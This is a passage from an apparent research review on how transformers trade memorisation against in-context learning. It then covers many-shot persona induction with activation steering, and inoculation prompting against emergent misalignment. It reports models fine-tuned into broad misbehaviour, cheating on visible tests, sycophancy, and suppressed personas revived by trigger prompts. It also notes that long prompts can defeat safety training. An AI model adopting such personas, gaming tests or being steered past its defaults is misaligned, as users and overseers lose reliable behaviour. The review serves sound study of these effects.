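- **L_G and L_M** are the average losses of the generalising and memorising predictors on the training tasks.
- **K_G and K_M** measure complexity as the length, in bits, of the shortest program for each predictor. A memorising program has to include the list of tasks.
- **α, β and γ** are constants that the researchers fit to the network's behaviour.

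The complexity term comes from assuming that a strategy's initial probability halves with each extra bit of K^β. The loss term represents the evidence, which would grow in proportion to N for an ideal learner. Networks gain less from each further step, and α accounts for this. The theory then predicts the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors, with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on memorising.

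For a small example, let α be 0.5 and γ be 1. Suppose memorising lowers the loss by 0.1 and carries a complexity penalty of 20:

| Training steps | Loss term | η | Weight on memorising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10.0 | −10.0 | 0.005% |
| 30,000 | 17.3 | −2.7 | 6% |
| 40,000 | 20.0 | 0 | 50% |
| 50,000 | 22.4 | 2.4 | 91% |
| 90,000 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 99.995% |

The network generalises first and then switches fairly abruptly to memorising, although nothing in its data has changed. More tasks delay the switch because the list of tasks takes longer to write down. Knowing the list is also less of an advantage, because a long list of random urns covers most of the possible mixes. If the penalty for the list's length doubled and the advantage of knowing it halved, the switch would come at 640,000 steps, sixteen times later. A researcher who stopped at 100,000 steps would see a network that generalises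 and might infer a threshold in the number of tasks.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on urns, regression and a labelling task. They estimated complexity by compressing each predictor's code together with any tasks it stores. They fitted the three constants separately for each of 72 combinations of task, context length and network width, using 80% of the results and holding back the rest. Each combination covered 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks. On regression, the formula's predictions explained 97% of the variance in the networks' outputs. Their rank correlation with the outputs was 0.97 on urns, and their average agreement was 0.92 on labelling. Wider networks memorised more, which the formula represented with a smaller β.

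These fits are close for a formula with three constants, but they cover only sequences from the training tasks, so they don't test its predictions for new tasks. The complexity measure also failed in three of the labelling conditions. Networks with few items to learn clearly tended to memorise them, although the two compressed programs were about equally long, so Wurgaft and colleagues had to multiply the length of the generalising program's code by five. A copying operation that takes a few lines of code can evidently be hard for a transformer to learn. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* proposes a similar trade-off and avoids this problem by measuring complexity from the network's weights. That measure cannot be applied to an ideal predictor, however, so the account is only qualitative.

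Cagnetta and Christensen explain the same order of events for urns without fitting any constants. With 512 urns and 32 colours, a memorising network must learn about 16,000 probabilities, which it can do only after seeing more than that many balls. The counting rule belongs to a family described by 1,024 (32²) numbers, however many urns there are, so the network learns this general procedure first when there are enough urns. One-layer transformers matched both predictions. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the general procedure must eventually fade as the data grow, unless something limits the network's size or training.

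In Cagnetta and Christensen's experiments, the data needed for memorising grew in proportion to the number of urns. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the training time needed grew faster than that. The results are compatible because Cagnetta and Christensen tuned the training for each dataset, and a fixed training procedure probably uses data less efficiently.

### A race between circuits

A network can start to generalise while it still has room to memorise. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, tested a one-layer transformer that had to label an item. The context held 100 labelled items, always including the one in question, so the network could either copy the label or memorise it. Networks memorised when the training set had far fewer than 10,000 items and copied when it had far more. The part of the network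 that memorises could learn up to 50,000 items when trained by itself, so lack of room did not cause the switch.

Nguyen and Reddy explain the threshold as a race between memorisation and copying. In their model, the feed-forward layers memorise, attention copies, and the network adds the two outputs. Copying develops at a speed proportional to c/N, where N is now the number of items in the context and c is the average probability that memory alone assigns to the wrong label. At the start c is one half, and it falls towards zero as memory improves. If memorisation eliminates the error before copying develops, the network never learns to copy, because no error remains to drive that learning.

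The time needed to learn copying grows in proportion to N and does not depend on the number of items in the training set, K. The time needed to memorise them grows roughly as K^0.7. Setting the two equal gives the threshold K\*:

K\* ∝ N^(1/0.7) ≈ N^1.43

The measured exponent in the transformer was 1.41, so doubling the context length multiplies the threshold by about 2.7. The threshold rises because copying takes longer to learn when the context is longer, so the model more often memorises before it learns to copy.

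The time needed to learn copying also depends exponentially on the network's random starting weights. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks with 9,666 items, a number close to the threshold. Some learned to copy early and others never did, with few in between.

Once copying dominates, memorising continues very slowly. In this model, copying fades only if the penalty on large weights is stronger for attention than for the feed-forward layers. This fits the earlier finding by Singh and colleagues that penalising only the attention layers did not preserve in-context learning.

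Two years later, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found that speed and capacity each set a threshold. Their tasks were Markov chains, which are random sequences in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. The network had two layers and there were ten symbols. All networks began by predicting from the overall frequency of each symbol, and what came next depended on the number of chains:

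| Chains in training | What the network learns next |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | To memorise the chains |
| About 94 to 7,000 | The general procedure, and later to memorise the chains |
| More than about 7,000 | The general procedure, which then persists |

The general procedure uses an induction head. The memorising circuit averages information about neighbouring symbols into a single vector that identifies the chain, and a later layer turns this vector into a prediction. When Gibson and colleagues took the vector from a sequence produced by one chain and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from another chain, the network predicted as if the sequence came from the first chain.

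The threshold at 94 depends on how fast the network forms the induction head and how fast it memorises. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the training of the attention that builds the induction head, without changing what the network could compute, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by giving the network the identity of each chain, the threshold rose about tenfold.

The threshold at 7,000 probably depends on capacity. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that makes the prediction lowered the threshold tenfold. The 7,000 figure is extrapolated from how steeply the wait before memorising increased, and a separate estimate gave about 5,000. Such an upper limit could explain why Raventós and colleagues' networks kept improving at the general procedure with 32,768 tasks, and why larger networks had a higher threshold.

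### When the right answer changes

The training tasks stayed the same throughout all these experiments. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) let them change in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, using an idea from biology. A species can evolve a fixed trait if its environment is stable. If the environment varies, individuals do better to adjust during their lifetimes, as long as they have reliable cues. Water fleas, for example, grow a protective helmet only when they detect chemicals from predators. By analogy, a model should rely more on its weights when its environment is stable, and more on its context when the context provides reliable cues.

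Ku and colleagues varied two properties of the training data:

- **Environmental stability** is how far the correct answers stay the same from one training step to the next.
- **Cue reliability** is how accurately the examples in a prompt show the current answers.

They used two tasks. In one, the network saw ten points on a sine wave and had to predict another. The wave's height and position, θ, changed at each step:

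θₜ = α·θₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)·(new random values)

α measures stability. Noise in the ten points made the cues less reliable. In the other task, each of Omniglot's 1,623 characters had a label of 0 or 1, which could flip between training steps. The prompt showed two labelled characters, one of which was the same as the query, and each label was correct with probability ρ. For this task, α = 2p − 1, where p is the probability that a label stays the same from one training step to the next.

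To measure the network's preference, Ku and colleagues used conflict tests, with prompts based on an unrelated wave or set of labels. They compared the network's prediction with the answer implied by the context (error E_context) and with the current training answer (error E_weights):

preference for context = E_weights / (E_context + E_weights)

A score of 1 means the network relies only on the context, and a score of 0 means it relies only on its weights. For example, a network with an error of 0.1 against the context's answer and 0.9 against the training answer has a score of 0.9.

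Both predictions held after 50,000 steps of training. On sine waves, the score fell steeply as stability increased, and networks in a fully stable environment relied almost entirely on their weights. In changeable environments, networks used the context more when cues were more reliable. On Omniglot, cue reliability mattered most whenever α was below 0.95. Even α = 0.95 is not very stable for a single character, because each character is the query about once in 13 steps, and by then its label has a 24% chance of being different.

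In the sine-wave experiments, raising α makes the waves more alike over the whole of training as well as from one step to the next, because the formula for θ averages old and new values. At α = 0.8, the waves' height and position vary only a third as much as the new random values do, so a single average wave already fits fairly well. Some of the shift towards the weights may therefore come from this loss of variety rather than from stability.

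The order in which networks learned to use their context and their weights differed between the tasks. In a stable environment, networks trained on Omniglot first used the context and gradually shifted to using their weights. On sine waves with α = 0.8, networks first used their weights and later learned to use the context.

Ku and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard each strategy is to learn, which they measured as the total loss a network accumulates over training when only that strategy can work. Using the context was easier on Omniglot, where it means copying a label instead of memorising 1,623 of them. On sine waves, it was easier to use the weights, because one average curve is easy to store but fitting a new curve to ten points is hard. In both tasks, the networks learned the easier strategy first. When Ku and colleagues made memorising easier by cutting the number of characters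 to 100, the Omniglot networks used their weights first.

### Best for the data or easiest to learn

The theories of Wurgaft and colleagues and of Cagnetta and Christensen, like the per-item gate of Bryan Chan and colleagues, start from which strategy suits the data. Nguyen and Reddy start from what a network learns fastest. The two approaches often make the same predictions, because a strategy with little to store is usually quick to learn. The clearest test of the difference is an experiment in which Gibson and colleagues slowed the training of one circuit. The data, the network's design and the losses of both finished strategies stayed the same, but networks trained on about 94 to 190 chains memorised first instead of generalising. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula could match this result only with new values for its fitted constants.

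Nguyen and Reddy's results with 9,666 items also favour an explanation based on speed. Their networks were trained on data from the same source and differed only in their random starting conditions, but they ended up with different strategies. A formula that depends only on the data and the amount of training would predict the same mixture of the two strategies for every network.

Over longer training, the data matter more. In several of these experiments, networks switched from an easily learned strategy to one with a lower loss, some moving from context to weights and others from weights to context. Ease of learning can still have a lasting effect if the easier strategy leaves too little error for the network to learn the other, or if the better strategy needs more capacity than the network has.

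When relying on the weights and relying on the context are equally accurate, the training data favour neither strategy. Ku and colleagues trained Omniglot networks with labels that never changed and context cues that were always right. After 50,000 steps, the networks still relied much more on the context than on their weights, as expected if the simpler strategy persists. But Singh and colleagues saw in-context learning fade under similar conditions in much longer runs, so Ku and colleagues may have stopped training too early to see it fade.

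One result fits neither kind of account well. In the experiment with 100 characters, the networks at first relied on their weights and later switched to the context, although the labels in the prompt were wrong 5% of the time. Each character's true label changed about once in 2,000 steps, and the character was the query more than once per step, so an ideal memory would have been wrong far less often than the prompt. But a real network needs time to overwrite an old label, and the training program made smaller and smaller changes to the weights as the run went on, so the stored labels may have become outdated more often than the prompt was wrong. Ku and colleagues did not test this explanation.

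## Examples in the prompt against a trained default

Besides facts and labels, training gives a language model dispositions, which are default ways of behaving such as a tone, a value or a habit of refusing. Like a memorised fact, a disposition can conflict with the prompt. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) added more and more examples of an unusual personality to the prompt and measured when models adopted it. In their account, training sets the starting odds against the personality, each example adds evidence for it, and behaviour flips when the total crosses zero.

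### Five personas and up to 128 examples

The five personalities, or personas, were psychopathy, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each came with 1,000 questions asking whether the model would make a particular statement. The persona's answer was yes to half of the questions and no to the rest, so a model that always gave the same answer would match the persona only half the time.

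The prompt contained up to 128 of these questions with the persona's answers, formatted as the model's own earlier replies, followed by a new question. For each number of examples, Bigelow and colleagues averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random prompts. Most of their results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. The first few examples changed its answers only slightly. Further examples had a large effect, which levelled off once the model gave the persona's answer almost every time.

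### Prior odds plus evidence

The explanation assumes that a model can write as many different characters. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes one such theory, the persona selection model. In this theory, a network learns to infer what sort of character is speaking by learning to predict text that many people wrote, and later training favours one character, the helpful assistant.

Under Bayes' rule, the odds of the persona against the assistant equal the prior odds multiplied by a ratio: how probable the examples are if the persona is speaking, divided by how probable they are if the assistant is. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The formula that Bigelow and colleagues arrive at is, without steering:

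log-odds of the persona = b + γ·N^(1−α)

- **b** is the prior log-odds, which is negative if the model's default is not to act like the persona.
- **N** is the number of examples in the prompt.
- **γ** sets how much evidence the examples provide.
- **α** sets how quickly further examples lose value.

The derivation starts with the case in which α is zero, where each answer that does not fit a character lowers that character's log-likelihood by a fixed amount. Every example fits the persona, so only the assistant's log-likelihood falls. But earlier measurements on language models had shown diminishing returns, with the nth example having roughly 1/n^α times the effect of the first. The total effect of N examples therefore grows as N^(1−α). Wurgaft and colleagues' formula for memorising and generalising has the same term, with training steps in place of examples.

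The model is equally likely to give either answer when the log-odds are zero, which happens at:

N\* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose every example adds 0.5 to the log-odds (γ = 0.5 and α = 0), which means that each answer is about 1.65 times as probable from the persona as from the assistant. A prior of −6 then takes 12 examples to overcome, and a prior of −10 takes 20:

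| Examples | Log-odds, prior −6 | Chance of the persona's answer | Log-odds, prior −10 | Chance of the persona's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.25% | −10 | 0.005% |
| 4 | −4 | 1.8% | −8 | 0.03% |
| 8 | −2 | 12% | −6 | 0.25% |
| 12 | 0 | 50% | −4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2 | 88% | −2 | 12% |
| 20 | 4 | 98% | 0 | 50% |
| 24 | 6 | 99.75% | 2 | 88% |

The evidence grows steadily, but the change looks sudden. With a prior of −6, the first example raises the probability by less than a fifth of a percentage point, while the twelfth raises it by 12 points. Someone who tested the second model with eight examples would see almost no effect and might conclude that its default was secure, although those examples had supplied 40% of the evidence needed to overturn it.

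Diminishing returns make a strong default harder to overturn. If α is 0.5 and γ is about 1.73, 12 examples still overturn a prior of −6, but a prior of −10 now takes 34. The change is also more gradual. With a prior of −6, the probability rises from 12% to 88% between about 5 and 21 examples, instead of between 8 and 16.

### Moving the flip point from inside

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour without changing the prompt. In activation steering, they add a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations as it runs. Bigelow and colleagues made a steering vector by averaging the activations for answers that matched a persona and subtracting the average for answers that did not. They multiplied the vector by a strength m and added it at the layer where it worked best, which was layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B. A negative m steers the model away from the persona.

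Steering towards the persona reduced the number of examples needed to flip the model's behaviour, and steering away increased it. The full formula therefore has one more term:

log-odds of the persona = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

The constant a measures how strongly the vector acts. In the invented example with a prior of −6, steering that adds 2 to the log-odds moves the flip point from 12 examples to 8, and steering that subtracts 2 moves it to 16. Near the flip point, a small change in either the steering or the number of examples can greatly change the model's behaviour.

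Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change in the prior because it shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. The formula alone can't establish this interpretation, since a fixed amount of extra evidence would have the same effect. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) gives some independent support for the additive form. It shows that, in a simplified mathematical model, steering multiplies each token's probability by a factor exponential in the steering strength. For a choice between two answers, this adds to the log-odds an amount proportional to that strength.

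In Llama-3.1-8B, the formula held only for steering strengths between −3 and 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two personas. With much stronger steering, the model's answers approached a 50/50 split between yes and no, even after many examples. A larger shift in the prior would push the answers towards one persona or the other, so very strong steering must do something other than shift the prior.

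*The Shape of Beliefs*, a later paper by Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), suggests why. They gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of random numbers and found that its activations followed a curve as the average of the numbers changed. They then steered the model in a straight line from an average of 300 towards 700. Halfway along, its predictions centred on 500 but were spread far too widely. Steering along the curve mostly preserved the original spread. A straight steering vector can therefore change more than the intended property, although this experiment did not involve personas.

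### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants separately for each model and persona. Each fit used 725 averages, from 29 steering strengths and 25 numbers of examples. To test the formula, they left out about three neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted the missing results:

| Model | Correlation with the model's answers | Correlation with its flip points |
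|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A high correlation with the answers is easier to get than it looks, because many of the averages are close to 100% and almost any S-shaped curve that rises in about the right place would predict those well. The flip points are a better test. But neither test shows whether a model's response to a few examples predicts when it will flip, because the missing results differed in steering strength and not in the number of examples.

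Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested this kind of prediction on small transformers trained on artificial text. They fitted several formulas to the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest. A Bayesian formula had an average error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the best alternative. But when they fitted complete curves from seven widely used language models, most differences between the formulas were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that the results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it.

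### What training does to the prior

Bigelow and colleagues did not compare models before and after assistant training, so their experiments don't show where the prior comes from. Arora and colleagues got more direct evidence by training small models on equal amounts of text from five artificial sources. The fitted priors came out roughly equal, as expected. They then fine-tuned the models on one source. After a certain amount of fine-tuning, the prior shifted abruptly to that source, and this took more fine-tuning in larger models. Small amounts of fine-tuning changed the prior much more than they changed what the models knew about each source.

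A different method, which trains a model to prefer one text over another, also changed that knowledge. It even lowered the probability of typical text from the favoured source, and all the formulas fitted less well afterwards. Whether training changes only the prior therefore depends on the method and the amount of training.

Arora and colleagues also compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning, using three of the personality tests. The tuned model had a lower prior for the unwanted traits, but with enough examples it showed them as fully as the untuned model did. They suggest that instruction tuning may be too small, relative to pre-training, to remove what a model has learned about characters with these traits.

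*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) offers another sign that an assistant starts with a strong prior for its usual character. When a model with an ordinary prompt reads text in another persona's voice, it at first gives low probabilities to the words that come next. Those probabilities then rise towards the ones given by a model whose prompt names the persona from the start. The paper calls its Bayesian reading of this result speculative, and any model that picks up a writer's style as it reads would show a similar rise.

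### Whether the model holds a belief

In the formula, a "belief" is a probability that Bigelow and colleagues infer from a model's answers. They assume that the chance of the persona's answer equals the probability that the model assigns to the persona. The two can differ because an ordinary assistant would sometimes give the same answer as the persona. If it did so on three questions in ten, the average would be 30% even if the model assigned the persona zero probability, and the formula would treat this as a prior log-odds of −0.85. Averaging over many prompts also hides whether each answer becomes gradually more likely or the answers to different questions switch abruptly at different points. Bigelow and colleagues note that their formula fits averages better than individual results.

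Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for the belief in the model's activations. They first recorded Llama-3.1-8B's typical activations after long lists of statements by each of three personas. For new lists, they calculated how much of each typical pattern the activations contained, with the three shares adding up to 1. As a list of psychopathic statements grew, the share for that persona rose:

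| Statements in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share for psychopathy | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The method almost guarantees the first and last values. With no statements, the three prompts are identical, so the shares must be equal. With 128 statements, the prompts have the same length and format as those used to define the typical patterns. The values in between are more informative and show diminishing returns like those in the formula.

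Yan and colleagues also used yes-or-no questions like those in the original experiment, with five personas. The share for the persona in the prompt correlated with the log-odds of that persona's answers, at 0.92 in Llama and 0.97 in Qwen-2.5-7B. This connects the activations to behaviour, but both quantities rise with the number of examples, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other. Yan and colleagues did not test whether changing the share changes the answers.

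Another of their tests gives reason to doubt that the share is a probability. They gave the model 32 statements, some psychopathic and some from a persona interested in science. The share for psychopathy rose almost linearly with the proportion of psychopathic statements. Suppose each statement adds 0.5 to the log-odds or subtracts 0.5 from them, as in the invented example. With 24 psychopathic statements and 8 of the other kind, the log-odds would be 8 and the probability above 99.9%, well above the straight line. The log-odds would follow a straight line, so the share may measure the balance of evidence, but it could also be an average of what the statements contain.

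Older language models failed a more general test of Bayesian learning. Suppose a model has seen some coin flips and gives heads a 70% chance on the next one. If it first invents 50 more flips, its prediction may change, but the average over many such attempts should still be 70%, because the invented flips contain no new information. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran tests of this kind on models including Llama 2 and GPT-4. The models passed when they invented only a few observations, but their predictions drifted when they invented many.

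Models can also weigh evidence unevenly. *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters* reports that language models learned more from better-than-expected outcomes than from worse-than-expected ones. The effect reversed for feedback about options the model had not chosen, and it disappeared when the task did not present the model as making choices. The formula for personas has no term for these effects, although it may still describe average behaviour well when all the examples have the same form.

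Even a genuine belief about the persona might not carry over to what a model does. The experiments measured whether a model would endorse a statement, not whether it would manipulate someone. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) found that long contexts changed both the stated beliefs and the behaviour of GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, but sometimes one changed without a full change in the other.

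### What counts as evidence

The number of examples is only a rough measure of evidence, because some examples reveal more than others. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared prompts with equal numbers of examples on two tasks. Examples that fitted only one possible rule led to more correct answers than examples that fitted several, and the difference generally grew with the number of examples. Averaging over random prompts hides such differences.

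A yes may also carry more information than a no. Yan and colleagues estimate that, with five possible personas, a yes to a statement that only one of them would make carries about 2.3 bits. A no to another persona's statement carries about 0.3 bits, because most of the personas would say no. Yan and colleagues suggest this difference as one reason lists of statements shifted the activations further than questions and answers did.

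The formula also ignores the order of the examples. In one of Sarfati and colleagues' experiments, the average of the random numbers jumped from 300 to 700 after the first 1,000 numbers. After another hundred numbers, a learner that gave every number equal weight would have estimated an average of only 336, but the model's estimate moved quickly to 700. Such a quick change is sensible for a learner that expects sudden changes. If models treat personas in the same way, a few recent examples of ordinary behaviour might undo the effect of many earlier examples of a persona. Bigelow and colleagues' main experiments don't test this, because every example in a prompt came from the same persona.

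Instructions may work differently from examples. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) identified the 20 attention heads that contributed most when a model learned a task from examples, and the 20 that contributed most when it followed a written instruction. In Llama-3.1-8B, only four heads were on both lists. The tasks were simple, such as naming a country's capital. An instruction could still add to the same log-odds through different heads, but these results give no reason to assume that it has the same effect as a fixed number of examples.

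### Differences between models and traits

The flip point varied with the persona. In Llama-3.1-8B, narcissism needed more examples than the other four personas, and steering affected it less. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the examples give a weaker signal of narcissism, which would explain both results.

Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model from the same family, began to match the personas after only a few examples. The formula predicted its answers as accurately as it predicted those of the smaller models, with a correlation of 0.98. An early flip could come from a weaker prior or from stronger evidence per example, and the number of examples alone isn't enough to tell which. The model's answers without any examples can help, because the formula sets their log-odds equal to b when there is no steering.

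The formula was less accurate for openness, a trait the models already tended to show, where the correlation was 0.87. The correlation was higher, at 0.96, on a task that swapped the meanings of sentiment labels for financial news. That task needed many more examples than the personas did. In another model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The vector may have failed to capture the persona, or the model may represent personas in a way that adding a vector cannot change.

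The choice of personas limits how far these results apply to other dispositions. Bigelow and colleagues chose traits that the models rarely showed by default but were expected to adopt almost completely within 128 examples. When α is below 1, the evidence in the formula grows without limit, so the formula predicts that enough examples would overturn any default. This may explain why long prompts can defeat safety training. However, the formula was fitted to defaults that do give way, so it cannot show that all defaults would.

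## Traits learned under a system prompt

Bigelow and colleagues measured how many examples it takes to overturn a model's default behaviour. Training data can determine whether a trait becomes part of that behaviour at all. In inoculation prompting, developers train a model on examples of an unwanted trait under a system prompt that asks for it, then use the model without that prompt. The model shows the trait much less than if it had been trained on the same examples without the prompt, but other prompts can bring the trait back.

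### Asking for the trait during training

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems whose answers were in Spanish and written in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model used both Spanish and capitals in unrelated conversations. They then repeated the training with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." When tested without that prompt, the model answered in English, often still in capitals. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the model later wrote Spanish with almost no capitals.

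The method also works when the two traits occur in different examples. After training on equal numbers of Spanish and French answers, the model used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When only the Spanish examples included a prompt asking for Spanish, the model later answered in French.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested more practical problems in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a small model on programming answers that cheated by returning the one value a visible test checked for. When the training prompts asked for code that passed only that test, the model later cheated less and solved more problems correctly. With two of the four prompts they tried, it did better than before training, although every training answer was a cheat. The same examples had presumably also taught it to write valid code and follow instructions.

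Wichers and colleagues also reduced three other unwanted habits: agreeing with users' wrong answers, writing abusive replies, and giving restaurant reviews a higher score whenever they mentioned ambience. Instructions unrelated to the habit worked much less well, and small changes in wording could matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers far more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

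### From insecure code to broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in many other ways, an effect called emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training models to write code with security flaws that nobody had asked for. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. In one case, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% when the prompts resembled a coding task.

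Tan and colleagues added the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every example in a training dataset of insecure code. The model trained on these examples very rarely gave misaligned answers without the prompt. The prompt had the same effect with a dataset of cheating on tasks and with one of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. These tastes are harmless, but training on them without the prompt had also caused some broad misbehaviour.

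*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that three 6.9-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 6.6% to 7.3% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, and 0.2% to 0.3% of the time after training with a strong inoculation prompt.

The effect depends on what the prompt says. A prompt saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error also kept the misbehaviour from spreading to other topics, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention the error did not. Without the prompt, the models that Tan and colleagues inoculated against malice no longer misbehaved broadly, but they still wrote insecure code.

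### Why a request can protect the default

Training changes a model's weights in response to error, so it changes them little when the prompt already produces the trait. Suppose a model chooses Spanish 1% of the time by default and 99% of the time when told to. If the training answer is in Spanish, the push on the log-odds of choosing Spanish is proportional to one minus the model's probability of choosing it, which is 0.99 without the instruction and 0.01 with it. Similarly, in earlier experiments, networks that answered successfully from their context stored less in their weights.

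Tan and colleagues tested whether the model must already connect the prompt with the trait. They first taught a small Qwen model to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers under the Alice prompt, and it still answered in Spanish under the Bob prompt. When they skipped the first stage, the same German training made it answer in German under the Bob prompt too. A similar experiment with capitals had a weaker result, so a learned association does not always work as well as a direct request.

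Wichers and colleagues describe the effect with a formula. In simplified notation:

change in the default = k·(D − P)

- **D** is how strongly the training answers show the trait.
- **P** is how strongly the model shows it under the training prompt before any training.
- **k** is the share of the change under the training prompt that carries over when the prompt is absent.

For an invented example, score a trait from 0 to 100. The model starts at 10 without a prompt, and the training answers score 80:

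| Training prompt | Score under that prompt before training | Default after training if k = 1 | Default after training if k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant to the trait | 10 | 80 | 24 |
| Weak request | 50 | 40 | 16 |
| Strong request | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Exaggerated request | 85 | 5 | 9 |

If k is 1, only a prompt that produces the trait can protect the default. The formula therefore predicts that prompts that produce more of the trait before training will suppress it better afterwards. Wichers and colleagues found correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five comparisons. The fifth is a problem for the formula because the prompts reduced cheating after training even though none of them made the untrained programming model cheat.

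Another explanation is that the prompt gives the model permission to cheat, so the model learns that it is following instructions, not that it is the kind of assistant that cheats. A member of the project abandoned that theory in a discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a post about these experiments. The newer view is that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training does not strengthen a cheating persona.

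*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) supports the newer view. Its method replaces the prompt with a small set of extra weights that produce the unwanted trait. Developers attach these weights during training, keep them fixed and remove them afterwards. Across nine set-ups, the method suppressed unwanted traits better on average than prompts did, although the extra weights contain no instruction permitting the behaviour. The size of the advantage over the best alternatives is uncertain.

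### When wanted traits are lost too

Inoculation can also appear to work because the model has tied everything it learned to the training prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. It corresponds to a low k in the formula. The last column of the table shows that even an irrelevant prompt then keeps most of the trait out of the default behaviour. A wanted trait that the prompt doesn't mention would also reach only 24 instead of 80, as in the first row.

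Riché and Warncke found both effects. They trained a model on playful answers in French and tried to suppress only the playfulness. A fixed request for playfulness also suppressed the French, and some irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about bismuth, suppressed traits too. When they rephrased the request in thousands of ways, most of the French returned and playfulness rose only slightly. When the training data was insecure code, however, rephrasing removed the protection against broad misbehaviour. Using one standard system prompt in training and another in testing was enough to reduce that misbehaviour considerably.

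Conditionalization cannot explain all the results. When Riché and Warncke repeated the experiment with Spanish and capital letters, irrelevant prompts did not suppress either trait, and Wichers and colleagues measured k close to 1 in GPT-4.1 mini. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also found that prompts asking for the trait reduced misalignment more than placebo prompts did. Both effects probably occur, in proportions that vary between set-ups. Riché and Warncke could not separate them, and each of their data points comes from a single training run.

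A model can fail to learn a wanted trait even when k is 1. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on answers that were both empathetic and playful, using a prompt that asked for playfulness. The model learned neither trait. Playful answers also tend to be empathetic, so the prompt had already supplied much of the empathy. The method worked when the wanted trait was playfulness and the unwanted one was brevity, two traits that are less closely related.

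Suppressing a bad habit also does not teach a model the right one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* notes that a model that stops agreeing with a user's false claim still has to correct it, and reports that inoculation rarely led to genuine correction. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues examined, inoculation made the model more likely to misbehave when explicitly asked to.

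### The trait returns under other prompts

Tan and colleagues tested their inoculated insecure-code models with new system prompts. The models behaved well with no prompt, or with one describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. "You are evil" brought the broad misbehaviour back. "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code" also did so to some degree, even though neither mentions malice and the second describes the opposite of what the models had learned to do.

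Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found more such triggers in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). Their inoculated GPT-4.1 models gave misaligned answers up to 31% of the time under prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original GPT-4.1 and models trained on secure code did not misbehave under the harmless prompts, so those prompts alone cannot be the cause.

When the training prompt is restored, an inoculated trait can appear more strongly than it does after ordinary training. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset in which 90 answers, all in a distinctive format, match Adolf Hitler's biography. After ordinary training, models asked for their name in that format said "Hitler" 31% of the time. They also trained ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven gave that name at most 1% of the time. With the training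 prompt restored, the rate was close to 100% in the nine models where inoculation had worked.

The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect in some models but brought the persona back 90% of the time in others, although the models differed only in the random conditions of their training. The results also depended on the inoculation prompt. When it asked for the sort of answer a well-known 20th-century person might have given, the persona returned only under very similar prompts.

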